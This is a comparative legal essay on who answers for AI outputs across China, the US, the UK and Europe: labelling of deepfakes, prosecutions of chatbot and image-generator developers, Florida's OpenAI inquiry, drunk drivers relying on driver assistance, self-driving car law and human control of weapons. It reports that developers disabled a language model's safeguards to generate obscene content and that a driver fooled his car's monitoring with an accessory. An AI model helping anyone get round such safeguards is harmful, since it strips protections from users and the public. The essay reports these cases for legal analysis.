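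Reports from users are discouraging. China Daily (2025) found that some merchants evade the platforms' checks by masking the label or putting it in an obscure corner of the screen. The team of the actress Wen Zhengrong reported about 50 deepfakes of her in one day. According to City News Service, the platforms promptly removed many of them, but they soon came back in new forms. When Wen challenged a stream that used her image, the account blocked her. These are anecdotes from people with a grievance, but they describe sellers who have a strong motive to hide the label and risk little by doing so.

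Labels can also disappear without anyone meaning to remove them. Metadata is usually lost when someone records the screen, and many platforms discard it when they compress an upload. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with such metadata to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers it was not real. A watermark in the picture lasts longer, though heavy editing can damage it. People who run an open model on their own computer may be able to switch the marking off. The EU requires providers of complete open-source generators to mark their output, but it exempts those who release only a component, such as a model that someone else builds into a system.

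The stranger in the example may therefore remove both labels unintentionally by recording the video on his phone and cropping the edges. In China, the second network would have to look for other traces of AI generation. In the EU, the provider would have met its obligations, and so would the rival shop if it had labelled the original. Viewers of the second copy would still be deceived, though nobody would have breached the AI Act.

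PPC Land reports that Meta signed the EU code but warned against a growing array of labels "overwhelming people". Meta has a commercial interest in fewer rules, but the concern is reasonable, because viewers may stop noticing labels if they appear on every retouched photograph. Viewers may also trust any video without a label, which would help people who remove them.

California's rules also cover genuine recordings. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones sold there must, as far as technically feasible, build in hidden disclosures of how and when the device captured a recording. Someone who films a real event will then have evidence to support the recording's authenticity, and a forger will gain less by stripping the label from a fake, because a video with no history will prove very little. The rule will disadvantage people with older devices and those, such as witnesses to a crime,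 who have good reasons to remove the data from a genuine recording.

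## Developers prosecuted for what their chatbot wrote

Labelling content as machine-generated does not make illegal content legal. Making or distributing pornography for profit is a crime in China, and in December 2026 an appeal court in Shanghai upheld prison terms for two people whose chatbot had written sexual messages to its users. Nobody charged the users, who had taken part in the conversations.

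The app AlienChat offered young people AI characters as companions. Its developers, known in press reports by the pseudonyms Wang and Li, launched it in 2023 using a foreign language model and altered the system so that its safeguards stopped working. In April 2024, users reported the app and police arrested both developers. By then it had about 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of them paying, and had collected more than 3.63 million yuan (about 520,000 US dollars) in fees, according to Cao (2026), in *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk*.

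Police examined 12,495 chats by 150 randomly chosen paying users and classed 3,618 of the chats, or 29 per cent, as obscene. All but nine of the 150 users had at least one such chat, according to Yangtse Evening Post's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026). The sample is a poor guide to the other 92,000 users, who did not pay and may have wanted something different. Both sides can use these figures. An app built for obscene chat would be expected to produce it with nearly every paying customer, but 71 per cent of the chats were not obscene, so what each user typed probably mattered too.

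In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court convicted both developers of producing obscene materials for profit, and sentenced one to four years and the other to eighteen months. On 3 December 2026 the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court upheld both sentences but changed the offence to producing and disseminating obscene materials for profit. The appeal judgment is final. The public knows of it only through a defence lawyer and a defendant's family, so the court's reason for adding "disseminating" is not public.

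### A different offence at each stage

The authorities had disagreed about the offence from the start. The Beijing News's *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判* (2026) lists what they chose in Wang's case.

| Stage | Offence |
|---|---|
| Police open the case | Illegally using an information network |
| Police detain Wang | Producing obscene materials for profit |
| Prosecutors approve his arrest | Producing and disseminating obscene materials for profit; illegally using an information network |
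| Police pass the case to prosecutors | Producing obscene materials for profit; illegally using an information network |
| Prosecutors bring charges | Disseminating obscene materials for profit |
| Trial court convicts | Producing obscene materials for profit |
| Appeal court decides | Producing and disseminating obscene materials for profit |

One article of China's Criminal Law covers producing, disseminating, copying, publishing and selling. A court names whichever of these acts it finds proved, and all carry the same penalties, so the appeal court could change the offence without changing the sentences. Illegally using an information network is a separate offence with a maximum sentence of three years. A conviction for it would have punished Wang for setting up the service, whoever wrote the messages, but could not have supported a four-year term.

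The conviction for producing the messages stands only if the developers count as having made them. If the users made them, there may be no crime, because writing sexual text for one's own reading, without selling or spreading it, is not an offence in China. If the model made them, there is nobody to convict. The South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* reports the view of Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, that the developers supplied a tool and at most helped the users. Yan questions punishing the helpers when nobody has charged the people they helped.

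Dissemination avoids that question but raises the question of whether a message sent to one person in a private chat has been disseminated. The trial court accepted that the chats lacked the features of dissemination, according to Zhang (2026), in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*, a report for the news service Yicai. A website that shows one film to 24,000 members plainly disseminates it, even if each member watches alone, but AlienChat's members each received different text, which did not exist until they typed something. The answer depends on whether one looks at the single chat or at the whole service. Xu Hao, a Beijing lawyer quoted by Cao, looks at the whole service and says that although the chats may look private, the models and platforms behind them are public.

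The appeal court may have agreed with him, or it may have been thinking of the app's public rankings of popular characters and its rewards for their creators, which the trial court had described as ways to attract more users. Either way, the combined offence treats the developers as both makers and distributors.

### The defence and the trial court's answers

Wang's lawyer, Zhou Xiaoyang, argued that his client had never meant to build a pornographic chatbot and had only wanted livelier characters that met users' emotional needs. The trial court treated the alterations as evidence of intent. It also noted that the developers' review system checked only the characters' backgrounds, not what users and the model wrote to each other.

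Zhou's second argument was that his alterations had not caused the obscene content, because the foreign models of the time were prone to sexual replies anyway. Technical experts supported him. The court answered that without the repeated alterations the model would not have kept generating obscene content. On appeal, Zhou asked for an experiment to see whether the same alterations would always lead to such content. The law does not require this, since a change can cause a result by making it much more common. A comparison with the unaltered model would have been more useful, but no report mentions that anyone ran one. 网易's *大量用户跟AI聊天内容“涉黄”，App开发者、运营者被判刑* (2026) reports that the appeal court found its own expert, who testified on 21 May 2026, mainly about whether large language models have obvious flaws.

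Zhou also said that the users had steered the conversations and that private chats did little harm. The court responded that the number of obscene chats, the number of members and the income all far exceeded the thresholds at which the conduct becomes criminal. That scale makes the case serious if a crime took place, but it does not help to decide who produced the messages.

On that point the court relied on China's 2023 measures for generative AI, which make a provider responsible as a producer for generated content. Zhou objected that the app was already running when the government issued them. The court replied that the defendants, as industry insiders, knew of the measures but still did not do a security assessment or register with the regulator. That is a fair answer about their later conduct, but it is less clear that an administrative rule about who must manage content can settle what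 "producing" means in a criminal statute. A regulator may sensibly hold a provider responsible for text it did not make, but a criminal court has to find that the defendant did the act. The court's better ground was its finding that the defendants' own alterations had played a decisive role in what the model wrote.

That finding also explains how the case fits with Liang's in Hangzhou, where the court held that a provider cannot sufficiently foresee or control what its chatbot generates. Neither company could predict a particular sentence, but AlienChat's developers had worked to make one kind of content likely. Nobody suggested that Liang's provider intended its app to make up campuses.

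Finally, Zhou argued that the authorities should have begun with a warning or a correction order, since the field was new and the company was a start-up. Chinese criminal law has one offence that works this way, which a network provider commits only if it neglects its security duties and then refuses a regulator's order to correct the problem. That offence suits a company that has been careless about its filters, but not developers who, the court found, had disabled the safeguards themselves.

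### Substantive control in Yuyao

A court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, gave fuller reasons in a case about pictures. Legal Daily's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) reported the case in November. The main defendant, Zheng, had been a core AI programmer at a large Chinese games company. He and five others altered a model so that its safeguards failed, and opened a paid service on an overseas platform in January 2025. Users chose a character, chatted with it and paid extra for pictures. By the time police intervened that summer, the service had generated more than 370,000 still pictures and 6,000 moving ones, and had earned 24,000 US dollars. Examiners sampled 12,500 of the still pictures and classed more than 9,000 as obscene.

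All six received sentences of 37 to 46 months, along with fines, for producing obscene materials for profit. None appealed. Zheng's team had earned about a twentieth as much as AlienChat, yet their sentences were close to Wang's.

The defendants argued that the users had picked the characters and given the instructions. The court replied that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built, so the defendants had "substantive control" over the output and had directly caused it. Zhu Zhanglin, the judge in charge, defined producing as expressing an idea or feeling in obscene material by conceiving, designing and arranging it.

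Her definition sounds much like authorship in copyright, and in Li v Liu the Beijing Internet Court found that the user, Li, had conceived and arranged the picture. Li also worked within a framework that other people had built. Both rulings can still be right, because the courts asked about different features of a picture. Li's claim rested on the choices that made his picture original. The Yuyao pictures were criminal because they were obscene, and the developers had settled on obscenity before any user arrived. On this reasoning, a court should acquit a developer whose safeguards a user defeats, because the user has then chosen the illegal feature.

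In a third case, in Jinhua, the court convicted users. Seven people had used AI image software to make obscene pictures of characters from Chinese animation, and sold more than 130,000 of them in fan groups for over 160,000 yuan, about as much as the Yuyao service earned. On 26 October 2026 they received suspended sentences of eight months to two years, according to 中国新闻周刊's *确认了：系淫秽物品！陈某（00后）等7人获刑* (2026). The court took into account their clean records, their confessions and their return of the money, so the gap between their sentences and those in Yuyao does not by itself show that courts treat developers more harshly than users. The article mentions no charge against the makers of the software.

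Judge Zhu suggested that courts should distinguish mass generation from generation on request, and public distribution from closed chats. She would also give less weight to the number of items, because one click can now produce hundreds, while Chinese sentencing thresholds for obscene material date from a time when each picture or text took effort to make. The Yuyao ruling came from a trial court, and the Shanghai appeal court has not published its reasons, so judges elsewhere have little guidance beyond the outcomes.

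### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

The first American attempt to hold an AI developer criminally responsible for its chatbot's words concerns a shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. After reviewing the gunman's conversations with ChatGPT, prosecutors opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said, "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder" (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026).

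Florida treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as equally guilty of it, but its jury instructions require that the helper consciously intended the crime to happen. Comparing the chatbot with a person leaves out this requirement, which prosecutors would find hardest to meet. They would have to show that someone at OpenAI meant to help a murderer, and nothing made public suggests that anyone did. Manslaughter by culpable negligence would require only gross recklessness, but the jury would still have to find that OpenAI's conduct, and not just the gunman's decision, caused the deaths.

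With the records that Florida demanded, prosecutors could work out who knew what. They include OpenAI's policies on users who threaten others and on reporting crimes to the police, lists of staff working on ChatGPT, and charts of its managers on three dates, the last being the day of the shooting. WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) reports that in September Uthmeier conceded that you "can't lock up a company behind bars" and said his office was looking at what executives had intended and known.

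American courts make it fairly easy to convict a company once an employee has committed a crime. In federal cases, a company is criminally liable for an offence by any employee, however junior, who was doing their job and meant at least partly to benefit the company. Some federal judges have also added together what several employees knew to establish what the company knew. Neither rule helps prosecutors if no employee had the necessary state of mind.

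Uthmeier therefore proposed a new law on 8 September. It would create criminal penalties for companies that own, control or distribute an AI system that takes part in a crime, including those with "practical control" over its design, training, deployment or safety settings (CBS News, *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*). He argues that "AI is not a silent tool" because it answers questions and helps with plans (MLex, *Tech companies should be liable for chatbot-assisted crimes, Florida AG says*, 2026). His office had not released the full text, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026).

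The phrase "practical control" resembles the Yuyao court's "substantive control", but the Chinese defendants had used their control to bring about the illegal content. If Florida's bill requires no intent, it will go much further than the Yuyao ruling, since every developer controls its own safety settings. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three civil suits over the shooting, arguing that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information. OpenAI would presumably make the same argument in a criminal court. The investigation was still open in September, and no charges appear to have followed.

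### American offences for users

American criminal law on AI images mainly targets people who use the tools. The federal Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, and covers fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from a real picture. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a child. Since May 2026, platforms built around users' posts must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission can act against platforms that do not, but the failure is not a crime. The act does not punish anyone for building the generator.

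Federal prosecutors have also treated the user as the producer. In 2024 they charged Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, with producing obscene images of children with Stable Diffusion. In February 2025 a judge let that charge stand but dismissed a charge of possessing the images, because a 1969 Supreme Court ruling protects the possession of obscene material at home, though not of photographs of real abuse. The government appealed. The Yuyao court, by contrast, convicted the developers of producing obscene material.

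Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares Chinese and American rules for companion chatbots. She says American legislators see the software as a neutral tool, let adults choose their own relationships with it and step in only for dangers such as suicide, while the Chinese regulator treats users as vulnerable and expects developers to build protection into the design. Her comparison describes the companion rules and the AlienChat case well, but Florida's proposal does not fit her description of the American approach.

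### Tools and senior managers in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has gone furthest in punishing people for supplying a tool. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI tool designed to create images of child sexual abuse, punishable by up to five years in prison. The offence applies even if no image exists. The act also covers people who make or supply tools for creating intimate images of adults without their consent. A general image generator that some users misuse falls outside the first offence because nobody made or adapted it for that purpose, but the offence does cover someone who alters a general model to create child abuse images, much as the Chinese offence covered the Yuyao defendants. The act also lets the government authorise people to test whether models can create child abuse images, since testers would otherwise risk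 committing a crime.

Since February 2026 it has been an offence in England and Wales to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to request one. A user who asks a chatbot for a fake nude picture of a colleague has therefore committed an offence, whether the court thinks the user or the software made the picture.

Large companies used to be hard to convict under English law because prosecutors had to show that the company's "directing mind", usually a director, had committed the offence. In big firms, such people are rarely close enough to the facts. Under a 2023 statute, if a senior manager commits an economic crime while acting within their authority, the company is guilty as well. The 2026 act extended this rule to all offences. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in running the whole business or a substantial part of it, which could well include the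 head of an AI product. If that person knowingly approves a tool adapted for making abuse images, the company has committed the crime too. But one senior manager must have committed the whole offence, so a company may still escape conviction if its engineers knew what the tool was for and its managers did not ask. Some American courts, by contrast, combine employees' knowledge.

### Italy, and the Grok images

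Around the turn of 2026, users of the social network X used Grok to turn ordinary photographs of people into sexual images without their consent. Some of the images showed minors, as the University of Passau's *Who bears responsibility for AI-generated child pornography?* recounts.

European laws mostly applied to users. Italy's AI law of September 2025 made it a crime, punishable by one to five years in prison, to cause someone unjust harm by spreading, without their consent, images, videos or voices falsified with AI that could pass as genuine. An EU directive of 2024 requires every member state to have a similar offence for sexual deepfakes by June 2027. The Italian law also told the government to write criteria for the criminal responsibility of people and the liability of companies, based partly on how much control they actually had over the AI system. This is close to the test the Yuyao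 court adopted, but Italy's parliament wanted it in a statute before judges had to devise one themselves.

Prosecutors in Paris, who were already investigating X, added Grok's sexual images to their inquiry. In February 2026 police searched X's French offices, and prosecutors summoned Musk and the network's former chief executive for questioning. The suspected offences included complicity in distributing images of child abuse. Complicity in French law requires knowing assistance, so the prosecutors, much like their counterparts in Florida, need to find a person who knew. They have better evidence, because the pictures appeared publicly on the company's own network for weeks. A manager who read the news in January and left the feature running would find it hard to plead ignorance. Ireland's data protection regulator also opened an inquiry into X, but that can lead only to fines and orders.

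The Passau researchers conclude that German law can also reach technology companies that tolerate such abuse. Tolerating abuse can matter because German courts treat a result as intended if the defendant recognised it as a real possibility and accepted it. Only the managers could be convicted, because Germany has no criminal liability for companies, though it can fine a company heavily when its managers commit offences. Providers that break the AI Act's new ban on systems that generate sexual deepfakes likewise face fines, not prison.

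### The Yuyao developers abroad

The developers on Zheng's team would probably have gone free if they had run their service from Chicago, Manchester or Milan and depicted only invented adults. American federal law forbids selling obscene material online, but prosecutors seldom use it over material for consenting adults. Italy's new offence and the British rules on intimate images protect real people.

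One old English statute, the Obscene Publications Act 1959, comes closer to the Shanghai judgment. It punishes the publisher of obscene material, and in 2012 the Court of Appeal held that sending text to one person in a private internet chat can be publication. An English court could therefore treat a chatbot's operator as publishing each message to each user, without asking who composed it. The Shanghai court may have read "disseminating" in roughly this way. Prosecutors' guidance makes an English prosecution unlikely where the material shows lawful, consensual acts between adults.

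The result changes if the service produced fake nude pictures of real women. The Manchester developers would be guilty of a crime for supplying the tool, even if no one had used it. In Chicago and Milan, criminal liability would fall first on the customers who published the pictures, and prosecutors could convict the developers only by proving that they had knowingly helped. In China, the developers would count as the producers of every obscene picture their customers ordered, under the Yuyao reasoning.

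## Drivers who leave the driving to the car

The Yuyao court convicted developers because they had settled what their software would produce before any customer used it. When a drunk man lets his car drive him home, Chinese courts instead convict the customer, because they treat the person who switched on the carmaker's software as the driver even though the software did the steering and braking. Judges and prosecutors elsewhere have mostly done the same, which suggests that responsibility stays with a human until a statute moves it to a company, and never passes to the machine. The criminal cases largely fit this pattern, but claims for damages do not, and one American statute appears to break it.

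### Where assistance ends

Engineers grade driving automation from 0 to 5, on a scale that the American standards body SAE International devised and China's national standard largely follows. At level 1 the car either steers or controls its speed. At level 2 it does both, but a person must watch the road constantly and correct the car. Tesla's Autopilot is a level 2 system. At level 3 the car does all the driving under set conditions, such as slow traffic on a motorway, and the person may look away but must take over on request. A level 4 car needs no such person, because within its operating area it can bring itself to a safe stop if something goes wrong. Waymo's robotaxis are level 4. A level 5 car could drive itself anywhere, but none exists.

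For lawyers, the important distinction is that up to level 2 a human drives with help, and from level 3 the system drives. The levels describe how the maker designed the system to be used, not how well it drives. A level 2 car may cover many kilometres without a mistake, but it is still level 2 because a human has to catch any mistake it makes. A maker can therefore leave responsibility with its customers by selling a very capable system as assistance.

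### Asleep in the passenger seat

One night in September 2025, a man surnamed Wang drove home from a restaurant in Hangzhou after drinking. At about 1.15 am he drove out again, switched on his car's level 2 assistance and set a destination. According to Yangtse Evening Post's *已经醉酒的他将车辆“托付”智驾* (2026), he had fitted an accessory that defeats the car's monitoring by imitating the grip of a hand on the steering wheel, and he then moved to the passenger seat and went to sleep. About twenty minutes later the car stopped near its destination and blocked the road, and passers-by called the police. Wang's blood contained 114.5 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres, above the Chinese drunk-driving threshold of 80.

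China punishes drunk driving on a road even if nobody is harmed, so the only question was whether Wang had been driving. A district court found that he had, sentenced him to a month and 15 days of criminal detention and fined him 4,000 yuan, about 580 US dollars. On 13 February 2026 the Supreme People's Court made this a guiding case, the type that carries the most weight with lower courts. Huanqiu's *辅助驾驶,车主不能免责* (2026) notes that the batch of five cases was the court's first on road-safety crime.

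The top court reasoned that an assistance system cannot replace the driver. The driver "is still the one who actually performs the driving tasks", in the translation given by The Star's *China top court says drivers responsible despite autonomous technology*. According to Cao (2026), in *China sees drop in traffic cases in 2025, clarifies driver liability*, the court added that someone who uses an accessory to evade the monitoring remains the driver even when not physically controlling the car.

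The first statement is literally untrue of Wang, who was asleep, but it makes better sense as a statement of whose job it was to drive. A level 2 driver has a duty to supervise, and if he could escape that duty by neglecting it, a man who climbed into the passenger seat would have a better defence than one who glanced at his phone. In effect, the court wrote its own deeming rule. The objection that judges should not stretch the word "driving" this far in a criminal case has less force here, because Wang set the car in motion and chose where it went. He would also have been guilty without the new rule, since he had already driven by hand while drunk that night.

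The accessory is also good evidence that he knew the car needed supervision, because he fitted it to fool the monitoring.

### Defendants who blamed the car

Later defendants had no such device. Tide News's *辅助驾驶≠自动驾驶* (2026) describes a Hangzhou man surnamed Mao who planned to drive out of an underground car park and then hand over to a hired driver. Instead, he switched on the driver assistance and later climbed into the back seat to lie down. After five or six kilometres without a response from a driver, the car stopped in the right-hand lane and sounded an alarm. A court convicted him on 23 November 2026. In Hunan, a man surnamed Zhou had more than twice Wang's blood alcohol and was asleep when his car hit a three-wheeled motorcycle and injured two people. The car drove on until police stopped it. He received three months' detention.

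A man in Chongqing contested his case more vigorously. According to Kankan News's *男子醉酒开辅助驾驶却睡着了* (2026), he drank two beers at lunch and asked his car by voice to take him to a law firm. The navigation system misheard him and chose a legal consultancy in Guangxi, a different region. He slept in the driver's seat through several alarms on the expressway, until the car switched off the driver assistance and braked to a halt in the overtaking lane. On appeal he blamed the navigation error and the failure to stop the car sooner. He also said he had only meant to rest, and he challenged the driving data, which had come from the carmaker.

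The appeal court relied on those data, which recorded him putting the car in gear and activating the assistance himself. An experiment also showed that the car could not start the function on its own. The court's conclusion that he drove is sound. His complaint about the data deserves more sympathy, since a carmaker has an interest in showing that its customer was at fault.

The Supreme People's Court's September 2026 guidelines on AI disputes address part of that complaint. According to Yicai's *读懂最高法新规* (2026), courts can require makers to hand over true and complete driving records. An injured person can also sue the driver and the maker together if the driver's fault and a defect in the car combined to cause the harm. Each pays according to their share of responsibility, or equally if the court cannot work out the shares. A company in China can therefore owe part of the compensation for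 a crash at level 2, even though only the driver goes to jail.

### Who answers for a level 3 car in China

In December 2025 China's industry ministry gave two level 3 models permits to begin trials, according to Caixin Global's *China’s Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026). The pilot rules require a safety officer in the driver's seat. The organisation that runs the cars must also meet requirements on monitoring, staffing and accident liability, according to the law firm Han Kun's *《关于开展智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点工作的通知》解读* (2023).

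Ordinary buyers will depend on a mandatory safety standard for levels 3 and 4, issued in July 2026 and effective from 1 July 2027. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide compiled with the help of language models, the system must be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver. A level 3 car must also monitor whether the person is able to take over. Caixin Global's *China raises safety bar for Level 3 autonomous cars* (2026) reported that the February draft required a car to pull over and stop if its driver did not respond. The case for blaming an unresponsive driver for a crash weakens as cars get better at handling that situation.

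China's national law does not yet settle who is responsible when a car is driving itself. Under a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, the maker or importer would be responsible for traffic violations committed while automated driving is on, unless it proved that the violation was unrelated to the function. MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that the legislature was taking comments until 26 September, and the revision was still a draft in late November. Cars with only driver assistance would stay under the ordinary rules, so Wang would lose under the new law too. In Shenzhen, under local legislation of 2022, the driver is liable first if there is one, and otherwise the car's owner or manager, who may then claim against the maker.

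The draft rule on violations does not settle who is criminally liable if a level 3 car kills someone. The legal scholar Pi Yong argues in *论自动驾驶汽车生产者的刑事责任* that existing Chinese offences hardly fit anybody in such a case, including a person in the driver's seat who fails to take over. Pi proposes making manufacturers responsible for managing safety after their cars are on the road, and punishing them in serious cases if they refuse.

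### Britain's user-in-charge

An English court dealt with a case like Wang's in 2018, except that the driver was sober. Bhavesh Patel had sat in the passenger seat of his Tesla on the M1 motorway, with nobody behind the wheel, while Autopilot drove at about 40 miles per hour. He pleaded guilty to dangerous driving, and the judge banned him from driving for 18 months.

Parliament has since passed a law that would move responsibility for some cars from the driver to a company. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, ministers may authorise a car for automated use only if it can travel safely and legally with nobody monitoring it. Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to meet that test. CMS expects this to be the manufacturer or developer in most cases (*Automated Vehicles Act 2024*). The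 person in the driver's seat becomes the "user-in-charge", who commits no offence through the way the car drives, even if it runs a red light. The government can instead suspend the car's authorisation.

The immunity ends when the car has asked the user to take over and the time allowed has run out. It also does not cover the user's own condition, so a drunk user commits an offence even if the car drives perfectly. It would not protect Wang, because assistance systems do not qualify and he would still have been drunk in an authorised car. Moving to the passenger seat would not have helped him either, because a user who leaves the controls keeps a driver's legal duties until somebody else takes over or the feature is off. China's top court devised much the same rule without a statute.

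The rule about drink makes sense because the user may have to take the wheel. The act also provides for cars that need no user-in-charge. A drunk passenger could lawfully sleep in one while a licensed operator dealt with any problems on the journey.

The company would not be guilty of the bad driving either. Its crimes under the act are giving false safety information and withholding it, with a heavier penalty if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. A regulator can also fine the company or take the cars off the road. That is probably more useful than convicting it of careless driving, though a bereaved family may disagree.

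Most of this is not yet in force. The authorisation scheme had not started by 11 June 2026, and the immunity does not appear to have started since. The part on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. Carrilho (2026) reports that the government is aiming for full implementation in 2027. A 2018 act makes insurers pay first for crashes that a self-driving car causes and lets them recover the money from whoever was at fault. It covers only cars on an official list, which appears to be empty.

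### Germany keeps the driver

EU rules govern the technical approval of vehicles but leave traffic offences to the member states. Germany legislated early. Since 2017, anyone who activates a level 3 function and uses it to control the car has counted as the driver under its Road Traffic Act, even without touching the wheel.

Unlike the British immunity, this rule deems the human to be the driver, but the law requires less of them. The driver may turn away from the traffic, provided they stay alert enough to take over without delay when the car prompts them or when conditions obviously no longer suit the function. If the car hits a cyclist while its driver is reading an email, the driver has probably not been careless. Someone asleep in the passenger seat could not meet this duty, and drink-driving law still applies to the driver of a level 3 car.

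The cyclist can claim compensation without finding out who was driving. The car's keeper, usually its owner, is liable without fault, and compulsory insurance pays. Germany has held keepers liable in this way since 1909, so when automated driving arrived, its legislature only had to raise the limit on compensation for deaths and injuries. That limit is now 10 million euros where an automated function caused the harm.

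A 2021 German statute allows driverless level 4 vehicles in approved areas. A human "technical supervisor" must be able to switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre remotely, and the keeper and the manufacturer also have duties. After a death, prosecutors would need to find a supervisor, engineer or manager whose own carelessness caused it, because Germany does not convict companies.

### American drivers and American operators

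In December 2019 Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla left a freeway near Los Angeles with Autopilot on, ran a red light at 74 miles per hour and killed two people in another car. Prosecutors charged him with vehicular manslaughter and did not mention Autopilot in the charging documents. He pleaded no contest, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years' probation.

Rafaela Vasquez had a stronger argument that she was not the driver. Uber employed her to sit in a test car that drove itself around Tempe, Arizona, and to step in if it failed. In March 2018 the car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road, while Vasquez had a television show streaming on her phone. Federal crash investigators found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly predicted her path. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking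 while Uber's system was driving, and had supervised its operators badly, they found, but they gave Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation.

She deserved some blame, because watching the road was her job. But people are bad at watching a machine that seldom goes wrong, and Uber had designed the job and cut the number of people in the car from two to one. Leaving responsibility with the human looks least defensible in this case, because the company could have done far more to prevent the death.

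Juries in civil cases can divide the blame between driver and manufacturer. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in Florida, in which a driver using Autopilot reached for a dropped phone and his car killed a young woman standing by the road. The jury awarded about 243 million dollars against Tesla, most of it in punitive damages. It did so under ordinary product liability law, without a special statute that moved responsibility to Tesla. The pattern of holding the driver alone responsible is therefore one of criminal and traffic law.

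Each state decides who counts as the operator when a car drives itself. In California it is the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever caused the technology to engage. Under a 2017 Texas statute it is the owner of the automated driving system. Even so, when officers in San Bruno, California, stopped an empty Waymo for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they had nobody to ticket. Since July 2026 California police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer.

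Florida comes closest to treating the machine as the one who acts, because its statute makes the automated driving system the operator whenever it is engaged. The people in the car need not have a licence or behave like drivers, so Wang could lawfully have been drunk and asleep in a Florida robotaxi. But nobody can fine or jail software, so if the robotaxi killed a pedestrian, prosecutors would face the same difficulty as in Florida's investigation of OpenAI.

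## Human control over weapons and other high-stakes decisions

China's top court treated a man asleep in the passenger seat as the driver, holding him responsible for a car he was not controlling. Rules on weapons, and on decisions about jobs, loans and benefits, apply before a case reaches court and require a person to stay in control. Drafters often say that this keeps someone accountable, but they also cite safety, military need and political control of the armed forces. These aims can conflict, because a court can blame an official who signs every decision without reading it, even though the signature does nothing to prevent mistakes.

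### Who answers for a weapon

The law of war requires attackers to aim only at military targets, avoid excessive harm to civilians and take precautions. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, including unlawful strikes in which a machine picked the target. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". China, the United Kingdom and all EU members have joined it. The United States has not joined, but it accepts many of the same rules as customary law.

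Criminal guilt is personal and usually requires intent or knowledge. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes that they knew or should have known about. But that rule applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, just as vicarious liability applies only if an employee did wrong, so it does not cover an error by the weapon's software.

In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts particularly harmful weapons, adopted eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. One requires humans to remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". No other agreed text on weapons comes closer to a doctrine of attribution, and the principle rests on the same premise as the rulings that software is not a legal person. The principles are not binding and do not specify which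 human is responsible.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap", because nobody controls their behaviour enough to deserve blame for it. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in 2007. If a commander launched a drone to destroy radar vehicles and it destroyed an ambulance with an unusual aerial, Sparrow would not blame the programmers, provided they had warned that the drone would sometimes make mistakes. The commander did not choose the ambulance and could not have predicted that the drone would attack it, and punishing the drone makes no sense. Sparrow believed that armies can fight justly only if someone can be held responsible for each death, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

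The usual reply is that the commander did decide to launch this weapon in this place, knowing what he knew about its errors. If tests had shown that it confused ambulances with radar vehicles, or if nobody had tested it near hospitals, the launch was reckless. If the tests were thorough and the area seemed clear, the death was an accident of a kind that already happens in war. A gunner who honestly mistakes an ambulance for a missile launcher in a dust storm commits no war crime either.

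I find no flaw in this reply in principle, but it is weaker in practice. Investigators can question the gunner and may find that he was careless. With the drone, engineers, testers, procurement officials and the commander may each have made some of the choices that mattered, and each may have acted reasonably. The gap is wider for compensation than for guilt, because states are generally immune from foreign lawsuits over their military operations. Since a 1988 Supreme Court ruling, American manufacturers can also escape liability for a design if they built the equipment to reasonably precise government specifications and warned of the dangers they knew about.

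### Four official positions

| Text | Wording | Force |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2012, revised 2023) | Weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Binds the Defense Department, which can rewrite it |
| UK defence AI policy (2022) | "Context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets | Government policy |
| China's paper for the UN talks (2022) | Acceptable weapons stay under human control; unacceptable ones have five features | Diplomatic position |
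| EU regulation on the European Defence Fund (2021) | No money for lethal autonomous weapons without the possibility of "meaningful human control" over strikes on people | Binding law, but only on funding |

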